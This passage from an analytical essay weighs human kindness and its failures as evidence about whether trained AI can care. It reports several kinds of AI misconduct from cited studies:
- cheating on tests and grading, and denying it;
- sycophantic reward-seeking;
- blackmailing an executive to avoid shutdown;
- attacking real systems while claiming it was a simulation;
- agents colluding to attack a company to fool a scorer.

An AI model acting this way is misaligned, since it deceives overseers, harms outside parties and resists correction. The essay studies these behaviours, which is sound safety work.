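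Someone else questioned whether kindness needs a special reward. They argued that people had to seem like good allies and that most became sincere ones, perhaps because it is hard to exploit friends in secret for years. Developers could put AIs under the same pressure, and could also look inside them and test them in ways no friend can. Byrnes replied that evolution could alter people's reward circuits over many generations, whereas programmers write an AI's reward function themselves and can't afford millions of large training runs to find a better one. If that function rewards seeming nice, a capable AI can earn the reward by pretending. He also thinks lying tires most people because it upsets them, not because keeping two stories straight is hard, so it would not tire an AI that felt no guilt.

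### Which failings would an AI share?

The answer depends on where its abilities and motives come from.

| Source of the AI's abilities and motives | Malice | Indifference | Good behaviour that depends on circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with an ordinary objective | Unlikely | Complete | It behaves well only while that serves its goals |
| Imitation of people | Possible, as in people | Mostly towards outsiders | Much as in people |
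| Search with social drives copied from people | Only if developers copy spite as well | Towards anyone the drives fail to recognise | Likely, perhaps with unfamiliar triggers |

Human vices provide very little evidence about the first kind of AI. If Byrnes is right, it would be ruthless because of the way it chooses actions, regardless of what people are like. It might still look like a human tyrant. It might help people while they could switch it off, then turn on them when they no longer could. An observer might say that power had corrupted it, though its goals would have been the same all along.

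The human record is much more relevant to the second kind, which many optimists hope for. The more an AI resembles people, the more reason we have to expect it to care about somebody, but also to neglect outsiders, make excuses and behave worse when nobody can stop it. A commenter quoted in *Current ML systems, like LLMs, probably possess primitive agency at best* was not very worried about human-like AIs as long as they were no more powerful than people, because we have a fair idea of how to keep people under control. But the commenter thought the history of autocracy showed that things usually go badly when a human-like mind gets far more power than everyone else.

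One of Byrnes's critics also cited Caesar's conquest of Gaul, the Belgian Congo and factory farming as reasons to doubt that human minds are as gentle as the optimists say. Byrnes answered that a person who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies is not a ruthless sociopath. He described Alice, a retired nurse who is snowed in with her dying daughter and knows that nobody will find out how she behaves. He expected more than nine in ten women like Alice to comfort the daughter rather than torture her out of curiosity or go and wash the dishes. He agreed that an AI could have this sort of kindness and still be callous towards humans.

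The commenter expected Alice to care for her daughter as well, but noted that many people decide not to look after their parents. People who had trained a superintelligence would be in the position of the parents.

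## Do language models show the same failings?

Today's language models got most of their abilities by imitating people, which Byrnes thinks is why they mostly behave well. But those people include swindlers, torturers and war propagandists as well as nurses, so the models can also produce what a torturer would say. Developers then train a model towards a single character, usually a helpful and honest assistant, but it can probably still imitate the others. Reinforcement learning may also teach it to pursue reward.

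When a language model does something callous, it may lack concern for the people it affects, be playing a role it learned from human writing, or be doing whatever it expects to earn reward. Experiments can partly separate these explanations. If the model is playing a role, clues about what sort of character it is should change its behaviour. If it is pursuing reward, its behaviour should follow its beliefs about what earns reward. Lack of concern is the hardest to establish, because an indifferent model and a caring one can behave identically as long as good behaviour is rewarded.

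### Narrow training, broad malice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they gave it extra training. They used 6,000 examples of an assistant that answers requests for code with code containing a security hole, and doesn't mention the hole. Before this training, the model gave no harmful answers to eight open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for. Afterwards it wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to the eight questions 20% of the time, although none of them concerned programming. It suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband, and it said that AIs should enslave humans. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers about half the time. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and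 the fine-tuned models were misaligned with both their users and their developers.

The same insecure code had no such effect when the user in the examples had asked for it, say for teaching. The model seems to have learned less from the code than from what the code implied about the assistant. Someone who secretly adds security holes to a stranger's program is probably malicious, and the model apparently began to act like a malicious character. Later researchers found a pattern of activity inside such models, which they called a "toxic persona." The bad training strengthens this pattern, which then appears in unrelated conversations.

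A learned role is therefore the best explanation. The fine-tuned models don't much resemble psychopaths. Cleckley's patients were charming, but some of these models praised the Nazis, which someone trying to exploit people would avoid. They are more like film villains. The helpful character is not very dependable, though, since a few thousand examples on one subject displaced it in a fifth of the answers. By comparison, a person who takes a dishonest job doesn't usually start recommending murder. But further training on a small number of good examples, even on another subject, notably reduced the harmful answers.

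It isn't clear whether newer models share this weakness. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 narrow sets of examples, such as incorrect financial advice. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on other subjects, using a score that allows for how badly the model behaved to begin with:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

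A model that deceived people in half its answers before the training and three quarters afterwards would score 0.5, because it had moved halfway to the worst possible rate. Average shifts ranged from 0.565 for the French model Ministral 3 to 0.001 for the Chinese model Qwen3.8. Control models, which were trained on good answers to the same questions, hardly changed.

The two newest models in the comparison, Qwen3.8 and Google's Gemma 4, changed least. That is encouraging, but Betley and colleagues had found the strongest effect in the newest models they tested. Qwen3.8 may also have changed little because the fine-tuning method did not reach parts of its unusual architecture. Gemma 4 shifted by only 0.079 on average, but by 0.425 in deception. Some of Ministral's bad result may be due to incompetence, since its scores on tests of ability fell by almost seven percentage points.

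Domingues and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about why the effect occurs. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is stronger on some questions than on others, and that they could use a model's internal activity before the bad training to predict how well it would answer particular questions afterwards. If so, the training works on associations the model already has, which again fits the idea that the model is playing a learned role.

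Bad training can also corrupt reward models, which stand in for human raters when assistants are trained. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports emergent misalignment in reward models, with little loss of general ability. This may matter more than a fault in a single assistant, because a faulty reward model can affect every assistant trained with it.

### Us and them

In an early test of group bias, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 56 language models complete sentences such as "We are..." (*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, 2023). Almost all of the models trained only to predict text wrote positively about their own group and negatively about outsiders, to about the same degree as people. Only some of the models further trained to follow instructions showed this pattern.

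This bias reflects the text the models learned from and is little evidence about whether they care. A model that completes "We are" is predicting what some person would write, and it belongs to none of the groups in question. The bias is therefore a learned role that developers can train a model out of. Hu and colleagues concluded that selecting training text more carefully would also help.

The bias can come back in newer models. Domingues and colleagues measured discrimination among other behaviours, and their narrow training sets moved Ministral 3 an average of about 70% of the way to the worst possible rate. Llama 3.3, an older American model, moved a third of the way, while Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 hardly moved. Across the eight models, training on insecure code moved discrimination 18% of the way. These models gave almost no harmful answers to Betley's eight questions, so a model can evidently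 become more prejudiced and still pass a general test of good character.

In the critics' argument, humans are the outsiders. In 2025 Walter Laurito and colleagues had several language models choose between products, academic papers and films based on short descriptions, some written by people and some by language models. The models preferred the machine-written descriptions more often than human judges did. A preference for a familiar style would explain this just as well as loyalty to other machines, but people who write their own descriptions would lose sales either way.

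### Pleasing the grader

Pursuit of reward better explains some other bad behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether a model tries to satisfy its grader or the people it is supposed to serve when it cannot do both. The grader, the automated process that scores the model's work in training, usually rewards what users and developers want, so the researchers had to create a conflict. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, which implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that implied the reverse. Both copies then faced programming tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

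gap = promise-breaking if the grader rewards finishing − promise-breaking if it rewards honesty

Højmark and colleagues did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training and were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 points. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. The gap is more informative than either rate alone, because documents about honesty seem to make a model more honest whatever they say about the grader.

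The same thing happened with harmless choices of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, o3 sided with the grader more and more as training went on. When only users and OpenAI's leaders disagreed, its choices changed comparatively little. Training that taught another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

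The late version of o3 was honest in roughly the same way as the shopkeeper who fears losing customers. This fits poorly with Turner and Pope's argument that a child rewarded with sugar comes to value juice, because o3 had, at least in part, come to pursue the reward itself. Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They also tested it only on programming, where it is unusually obvious that something will check the result, so a model might behave differently in an ordinary conversation. But they expect the problem to grow, because developers are doing more and more reinforcement learning.

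### How often models cheat

A model that pursues reward would be expected to cheat when that is the easiest way to a good score. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. These are some of the results for 20 models.

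| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The wider range among Google's models, from 8.0% to 62.8%, is more informative because it shows that frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of training a capable model.

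This kind of cheating can hurt people who have nothing to do with the task. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. That looks like indifference to the other team, though an agent intent on its score would do the same. A low rate of cheating doesn't establish that a model cares, either. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that seeks its grader's approval may do very well on alignment tests because it behaves in the way it expects will be graded well.

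Models cheat on difficult hacking exercises too. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on such exercises, 475 times each. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute counted a run as cheating if the model broke an explicit rule or went outside the limits of the exercise. It used an AI model to look for cheating, and that model may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

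The models could often identify the rules they broke. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Understanding a rule did not prevent these violations, just as understanding his orders did not stop Major Trapp from carrying them out at Józefów.

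Threats help to some extent, as they did with the diplomats in New York, though an honest agent would not need them. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under it, cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more under at least one set of instructions against it. The strictest set also made the rules clearer, so the threat may not account for all of the improvement.

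Outside the laboratory, people complain more about agents that do too much than about agents that cheat. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. Its classifier labelled 43.4% of the reports as overeagerness and only 6.0% as reward hacking, meaning cheating for a score. Nobody has verified these reports, and users may not notice when an agent has fooled them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller catalogue from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone.

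### Does it matter whether the model thinks it is a test?

Models can behave better when they think they are being tested. In a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, models managed email for a fictional company and learned from it that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut them down. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

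The model formed these beliefs itself, so the comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the better behaviour. But seeking the tester's approval would explain it, and Højmark and colleagues quote models that reason this way. One wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

Believing that a situation is artificial can also make models behave worse. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did because someone had set up the exercises wrongly. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it learned from one of them to get into a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly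 in its reasoning that all of this was a simulation.

Milgram's obedient volunteers said much the same after his 1961 experiment, but nobody can now test whether they had really believed it. Anthropic's researchers could run such a test on Mythos 5. They restarted the model from points within the incident and changed the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model was more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it attacked about as often as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to conclude that it came from real systems. Similarly, Konow's students judged more fairly when they had no stake in the outcome.

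So the belief in a simulation seems to have been partly an excuse. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and lists it with recklessness as the two faults behind the incidents. It found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise, and they didn't try to hide what they had done. That fits pursuit of success at the task better than malice. Any concern for the owners of the systems also seems to have been weak, because a model with much concern for them would have tried to find out whether they existed, just as a dictator who cared about the recipient would have clicked the button. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer, as a person worried about blame would be.

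The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Its behaviour was more like that of the volunteers who trusted Milgram's experimenter not to let them do serious harm. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, but when Anthropic reran the incident, it usually carried on.

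In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the situation was simulated, which this time was true, so it is hard to know what they would do to real victims. A model may behave well in a laboratory test to please the tester, or badly because it thinks nobody will get hurt, so the results can mislead in either direction.

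Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. The bias appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against reward having produced it directly. More training aimed at good character reduced it.

### Power and comrades

Experiments that vary a model's authority over others, as Bendahan and colleagues did with students, are hard to find. One of Betley's eight questions asked what the model would do as ruler of the world, but a model that answers it is only talking about power, like the participants in priming studies. The blackmail experiment comes closer, because the model had real power over the executive within the story. But the model was also under threat, and nobody varied how much power it had. These experiments give no good evidence on whether power would change a model.

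There is more evidence about what models do in groups. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and 700 went on to join the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

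Pursuit of reward explains that aim, but not everything the agents did. Some of them risked failing their own task to get information for what they called the "collective", which an agent pursuing only its own score would not have done. They may have been playing the part of a loyal team member, a common role in human writing. As at Józefów, loyalty to the group did not help the people outside it. The commenter who thought a language model would be hard to talk into an atrocity had assumed it would have no comrades. It is unclear from METR's figures whether the other 500 agents refused to join the attack or never got far enough to join it.

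## Does variation among humans show that caring can be strengthened?

People differ enormously in how much they care about others. Critics of the human existence proof treat this variation as a sign that caring is unreliable. Quintin Pope, replying in 2022 to the top comment on Turner's opening essay, saw it as a reason for optimism. He argued that if the process that makes people kind had no room for improvement, people would all be about equally kind. Since they aren't, someone who understood the process might be able to use it to produce more kindness than anyone alive has.

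Variation in a trait doesn't always show that it can be strengthened. Eyesight varies a lot, but mostly because eyes go wrong in different ways. The sharpest human eyes are already close to the limit set by the size of the pupil and the spacing of the light-sensitive cells. If caring were like eyesight, psychopaths would show how badly it can fail, and the kindest people would already care almost as much as possible.

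Maize is a better precedent for Pope. In 1896, agronomists at the University of Illinois began breeding maize for high oil content, sowing seed each year from the oiliest ears. Over the next century, the average oil content rose from just under 5% to about 20%, far above anything in the original crop. The differences between the first ears did indicate that the plant could change much more.

Caring seems more like the maize. Marsh's kidney donors are well above average in caring, and callousness is partly heritable. Natural selection would have limited caring, because people who gave everything to strangers would have raised fewer children. The kindest humans may therefore be as kind as people could be without raising fewer children, and a mind might be capable of more kindness than that.

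### Ten bits

Pope also put a number on the gap. He said that the difference between the median person and the most caring of 1,000 people amounts to only ten bits of selection, since ten halvings reduce 1,000 people to about one:

log₂(1,000) ≈ 9.97

Bits measure how rare a person's level of caring is. To work out how far that level is above average, we also need to know how caring is distributed. If it follows a bell curve, the most caring of 1,000 people will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 cm, so the equivalent is a man roughly 23 cm taller than average.

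| Size of pool | Bits of selection | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 20 | 4.9 |
| 8 billion | 33 | 6.4 |

The second ten bits of selection add only half as much as the first ten, and choosing one person from all of humanity takes only 33 bits. Training can apply far more selection. In Byrnes's hypothetical example, imitation alone supplied 322 bits. Pope wanted to understand what made a saint different and then do more of it, as the agronomists did by breeding from each new crop, rather than find a saint and copy her.

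### Choosing by an imperfect test

The arithmetic so far assumes that we can see how much people care. In practice we would have to use a test, such as a questionnaire or a money-sharing game. If the test and real caring both follow bell curves, the expected result shrinks in proportion to the correlation between them:

expected real caring = correlation × test score = 0.5 × 3.2 ≈ 1.6

If test scores had a correlation of 0.5 with real caring, which would be good for a test of this kind, the top scorer among 1,000 people would on average be only about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in real caring. A perfect test would find someone that caring in a pool of 12 people, which is 3.6 bits of selection. The top scorer on the imperfect test would also have about a 1 in 30 chance of caring less than the average person.

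Fakers make this much worse. Suppose one person in a hundred can fake a perfect score. A pool of 1,000 will contain about ten fakers, and the top scorer will almost certainly be one of them, even if the test works well on everybody else. A larger pool doesn't help, because it contains more fakers. Training has the same weakness, since all its hundreds of bits go towards whatever the reward measures. The late version of o3 was very honest when it had learned that its grader rewarded honesty, so it would have looked excellent on a test that always rewarded honesty.

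A trained character may be partly a performance as well. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined models fine-tuned to speak as particular characters. They did so fluently, but what they internally treated as true hardly changed. Emergent misalignment, the broad malice that can follow narrow bad training, changed it much more widely. One method of character training began to change a larger model's view of the world, so good training isn't always superficial. But the study measured beliefs about facts, which could change without the model coming to care about anyone.

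A person's circumstances can also be mistaken for character. In Milgram's experiments, between 1 and 37 of every 40 volunteers went to the highest voltage, depending on the version, though the volunteers were similar people. The University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* describes a smaller influence of circumstances. People who expected empathy with a stigmatised person to be exhausting tended to dehumanise that person, but this tendency disappeared when researchers suggested that empathy would be inspiring. If we picked the kindest of 1,000 people, some of their kindness would come from circumstances, such as having an easy week.

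This is less of a problem for Pope than it first appears, because developers control an AI's circumstances during training. USC Dornsife reports an encouraging experiment in which people came to care more about someone after that person's happiness had become linked to their own rewards. The effect was subtle, but it continued after the rewards stopped. Still, developers need an AI to keep caring in circumstances they can't control.

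The most important of these is power. Nobody has measured how strongly kindness in ordinary life correlates with kindness under unlimited power, because nobody has ever made the kindest of 1,000 people an absolute ruler. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since honesty didn't visibly protect Bendahan's student leaders from corruption as their power grew.

### Birds and aircraft

Pope reminded the commenter that aircraft rely on the same principles as birds but can lift far more. Another defender added that the Wright brothers didn't have to repeat the evolution of birds.

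The details of flight support Pope better than his short version did. Simply enlarging a bird fails. If every dimension doubles, the wings have four times the area but the body weighs eight times as much. The way round this is visible in the equation for lift:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

Other things being equal, a wing that moves ten times as fast produces a hundred times the lift per square metre. Birds are small because their muscles can't supply enough power for much larger bodies. An engine removes that limit, so someone who had only watched birds would have underestimated how much wings could lift.

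But nobody has an equation like this for caring. The commenter was willing to consider a mechanism that seemed likely to scale, and Turner admitted that he could fill in only parts of his account. The Wrights could also measure lift directly by testing small model wings in a wind tunnel, whereas an AI might appear to care only while people are watching. They could learn from fatal mistakes, such as the crash that killed the glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal in 1896, but there might be no second attempt if a superintelligence's caring failed.

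Pope's answer to this ignorance was to copy the process that forms human values, as a painter copies a painting. His host on AXRP objected that a camera gives much finer control than most people have with a brush. Pope agreed that the analogy fails there, because AI developers have no equivalent of the camera, and no other method of building intelligent systems comes close to deep learning. He welcomed an experiment in which Anthropic used human preferences throughout a language model's early training instead of adding them at the end. This made the training more like human learning, since children receive rewards from an early age.

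### Training a model to treat others as itself

Brain scans show that responses to one's own distress and to someone else's overlap more in extraordinary altruists and less in people with psychopathic traits. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to copy this feature of caring humans more directly by increasing the equivalent overlap in language models.

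They gave a model pairs of prompts that were almost identical. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to him. The researchers recorded the activity in one layer of the network for each prompt, and adjusted the model to reduce the difference:

overlap loss = average of (activity for self − activity for other)²

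A thief who knows where the valuable object is will go to the right room. A model that handles the two requests alike should therefore send Bob there too.

In the test scenario, the model wanted the object for itself, and Bob asked which room the object was in. The researchers counted the answer as deceptive if the model named the room with a cheap object.

| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When told to be honest | After overlap training |
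|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The training took about an hour for all three models together and did little damage. Gemma and CalmeRys lost less than half a point out of ten on a general test of ability. The models could also still tell themselves apart from Bob. When Bob had seen an object in a different place from where the model had seen it, the model nearly always predicted correctly where he would think it was.

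Results on new stories were mixed. In a treasure-hunt story, deception disappeared in the two larger models, but Mistral still deceived Bob 99.7% of the time. Even the deception rate before training depends on the set-up. A workshop summary, also titled *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, gives Mistral's rate as 95.2% before training and 15.9% after.

Carauleanu and colleagues also tested the idea on simple agents that moved around a plane. One agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal and earned a reward for luring the other to the wrong one. After further training that included the overlap loss, it behaved almost like an agent with no incentive to deceive, although it was still rewarded for deception. When the researchers averaged overlap over at least 500 episodes, they could also use it to tell deceptive agents from honest ones without error. This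 measurement may prove more useful than the training, since developers need a way to recognise systems that only seem to care.

None of this is evidence of caring, though. Helping a burglar find a vase is not kind to its owner, and a model that learned to name the most valuable thing in the story would score just as well. It is also uncertain whether overlap caused the change. In Gemma, overlap did not increase in the layers the researchers checked first, only in another kind they checked afterwards. They compared their method with an instruction to be honest, which is a much weaker baseline than ordinary training on honest answers.

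AE Studio, the consultancy where the researchers work, still listed self-other overlap among its projects in 2025. It also advertises that Yudkowsky called its work "not obviously stupid". Tests of self-other overlap on models as capable as today's are hard to find.

### Would the overlap last?

Overlap between how a mind represents itself and others might arise without special training. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge argues that a brain represents its own happiness and another person's in similar ways, so the value it learns to place on one extends to the other. He thinks empathic AI would be easier to align, but that empathy is no "silver bullet", since people who have it still wage war.

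Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that learning soon removes the spillover. Tofu looks like feta, but people who love one and hate the other easily keep their feelings about the two separate. The learning rule that Hein's team used for helpful strangers illustrates his point. Suppose a baby values a hug at 10 and, through overlap, values the sight of her brother getting one at 2. Watching gives her no reward, so with a learning rate of 0.3 the value falls to 1.4 after the first hug she watches, 0.98 after the second, and below 0.1 after the ninth.

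Byrnes allows that some special mechanism could prevent this correction, and the overlap loss is arguably an artificial mechanism of that kind. It acted on the agents in the plane the whole time they were earning rewards for deception. If his argument is right, their overlap would fade once the researchers switched the loss off and left the rewards on. Testing this would take few resources, and the result would be relevant because developers usually give models a great deal of reinforcement learning.

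A person can understand what someone else feels without sharing their motives. One of Byrnes's readers described coming from behind to win a strategy game, accurately picturing the opponent's dismay and chuckling at it. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that knowing what others feel doesn't determine whether an agent will use that knowledge to help or exploit them.

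Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, separated observing another's distress from sharing it, using simulated agents that had to keep their own internal state in balance. Some agents could only observe a partner's state, while others had their own state tied to it, so that the partner's distress became theirs. Only the agents with tied states helped. The environments were very simple, but the result suggests that a developer who wanted a more caring AI would have to strengthen the tie between its state and the states of others.

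### Too much sympathy

People already differ in how strongly they feel what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward, but strengthening it has drawbacks. According to *Social drives 1*, it makes people helpful but also gives them a reason to slip a harmless antidepressant, if one existed, into an unhappy friend's drink against her wishes. It can lead them to help the person in front of them at someone else's expense, or to relieve someone's distress now in a way that leaves that person worse off later. It also makes them easy to manipulate, since others can get what they want by acting miserable.

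Most people don't drug their friends, and Byrnes thinks this is largely because Approval Reward restrains them. Even a very sympathetic person wants others to think well of her, and they wouldn't if they found out she had drugged a friend. If he is right, a developer who strengthened sympathy alone might get an AI that was devoted to human happiness but ignored what people wanted.

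## Does "humans are not aligned either" support optimism or pessimism?

Some pessimists about AI say that humans are not aligned either, meaning that nobody should expect better from a machine. Some optimists use the same words to mean that badly aligned minds manage to live together. Both uses are possible because the sentence doesn't specify who or what humans are not aligned with.

### Aligned with what?

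Sometimes "humans are not aligned" means that they are not aligned with evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, so people speak loosely of reproduction as evolution's "goal". Humans don't share that goal, since they use contraception. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a warning that AI training, like evolution, may select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another.

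The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he reviewed the book's argument, argues that evolution could not have made people want genetic fitness as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model, by contrast, learns early on from human text what honesty and helpfulness are, so later training can attach a motive to a concept the model already has. The model might still understand honesty and not care about it, but its developers start from a better position than evolution did.

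Kindness to strangers is also one of the ways people depart from evolution's "goal" of reproduction. Someone who wanted only descendants would not give a kidney to a stranger. This mismatch is a reason to doubt that developers will get what they train for, but not that people care about each other.

People are not fully aligned with one another either. Bob wants good things for himself, and Sally wants them for herself. This can cause conflict even between good people. Two devoted mothers, for example, may compete for the last place at a good school. Parochial empathy, which is stronger for one's own group than for outsiders, makes such conflicts worse.

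Finally, "humans are not aligned" can mean that people do not act on the morals they profess. Nearly all of Bendahan's student leaders rejected the selfish option beforehand, and many then took it. This meaning bears most directly on whether caring is dependable.

It matters that the standard here is what people profess rather than what they do. One alignment writer pointed out that if "human values" means whatever values people's behaviour shows, humans are aligned with human values by definition. An optimist impressed that nearly everybody grows up with human values has then learned only that most people are typical. Other writers apply a much stricter standard, under which a superintelligence is aligned with humanity only if it would treat people well without police or courts to restrain it. People as a group evidently don't meet that standard, since every large society has police and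 courts.

### What the failings are evidence for

A fact supports a claim if the fact would be more likely were the claim true, and counts against it if the fact would be less likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the fact if the claim is true / chance of the fact if it is false)

For example, many people who love their families treat others badly when nobody can stop them. The table applies the rule to three claims, using invented numbers.

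| Claim | Confidence before | Chance of the fact if true | Chance of the fact if false | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning can produce caring | 95% | 70% | 90% | 94% |
| Human caring is dependable | 50% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| The caring of an AI trained to care would be dependable | 50% | 50% | 60% | 45% |

The bad behaviour hardly affects the first claim, that people learn to care, because we would expect an occasional ruler like King Leopold whether or not that claim is true. It is strong evidence against the second claim, that people care dependably, because dependable caring would have prevented the behaviour.

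The third row is the one that matters for AI, and its numbers are the hardest to choose because they depend on how the AI got its motives. The two chances should be further apart than 50% and 60% for a model that got its motives by imitating people, and almost equal for one that learned by search alone.

The effect also depends on what a person expected, so the same facts can encourage one person and discourage another. Someone who expected natural selection to produce creatures that cared only for their relatives should find the returned wallets encouraging, while someone who had thought of people as basically good should be discouraged after reading about Józefów.

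### Without a balance of power

Even a person who doesn't care about others has two selfish reasons to treat them well. They will work better for him if he does, and they may cause trouble if he doesn't. Both reasons depend on the others having some power. A reader of *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* asked whether human kindness stays stable over a lifetime only because people evolved, and still live, among many others about as powerful as themselves.

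A superintelligence would not need to treat people well to get their work or avoid trouble, because it could do the work better itself and nobody could threaten it. So if people treat each other well mainly because of the balance of power, an AI that cared about others as much as an ordinary person does would still lack most of what makes ordinary people safe to live with.

It is unclear how much of people's good behavior depends on this balance. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks people are mostly selfish, apart from their concern for family and friends, and quotes Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the baker's self-interest. He argues that even a completely selfish person would usually obey the law and keep his promises, because cheats tend to get caught and nobody wants to deal with them afterwards. Another reader objected that frauds work only because most people can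 be trusted. The reader thought it would be a catastrophe if nearly everyone were willing to steal and kill whenever they felt sure of getting away with it.

The experiments on anonymous conduct give some support for optimism, since many people stayed honest when no one could catch them, though only small sums were at stake. But if Barnett is right that self-interest explains most good conduct, an agent with nothing to gain from other people will have lost most of its reasons to behave well. That should worry anyone who wants to give human motives to a superintelligence.

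Several competing superintelligences might keep one another in check, but this wouldn't necessarily protect humans. Carlsmith imagines AIs that want staples and AIs that want thumbtacks fighting and trading among themselves, and humans would have nothing to offer either kind.

### Ten thousand temptations

Even a very well-behaved agent might not be reliable enough to hold power for long. Suppose an agent resists 99.9% of temptations, and whether it resists one has no effect on whether it resists the next. Its chance of resisting all of 10,000 temptations is:

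0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

That is about 1 in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of passing all 10,000, the agent could give in to only about one temptation in a million. A widely used AI could face 10,000 temptations in less than 15 minutes if a million copies of it each met one a day.

The calculation assumes that the temptations are independent, and in people they clearly aren't. Suppose that 999 agents out of 1,000 never give in and the other one always does. An agent picked at random still resists 99.9% of temptations on average, but it now has a 99.9% chance of resisting all 10,000. So we can infer almost nothing from the average alone about how long good behaviour will last, unless we also know whether the failures are spread evenly over all agents or concentrated in a few.

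Human failures seem to depend partly on the person and partly on the circumstances. In the dice experiments, some people were apparently honest however much they could have gained, while others lied whenever they could gain from it. But circumstances also mattered a great deal, both there and in Milgram's experiments. Very few people would have obeyed in every version of Milgram's experiment or defied the experimenter in every version.

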